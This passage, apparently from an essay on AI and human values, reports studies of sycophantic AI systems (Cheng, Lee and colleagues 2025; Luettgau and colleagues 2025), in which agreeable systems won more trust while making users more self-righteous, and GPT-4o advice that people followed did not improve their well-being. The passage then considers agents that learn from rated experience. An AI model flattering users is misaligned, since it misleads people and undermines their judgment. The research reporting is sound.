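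OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide cleaner evidence in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In their experiments, people discussed their conflicts with other people with either an agreeable AI system or a less agreeable one. Those who used the agreeable system rated its answers as better and trusted it more. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. The experiments measured intentions straight after the conversation, so they don't show whether anyone's friendships suffered.

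The trial in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) followed people for longer. More than 2,000 people in Britain talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a personal problem with their health, career or relationships or, for comparison, about their hobbies. Most of those who received advice later said they had followed it, but two to three weeks after the conversation their well-being was no better than that of the people who had talked about hobbies. People's readiness to follow the advice was therefore no sign that it would make them feel better, though the advice may have been harmless and some of it may take longer than three weeks to help.

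A system that learned only from measured experience would have to wait until the experience had happened. By the time the elderly man has lived in the care home for a year, the agent has let the flat to somebody else, so his ratings can improve only its forecasts for later tenants. If his values have also changed during the year, more ratings won't determine which values the agent should have followed.
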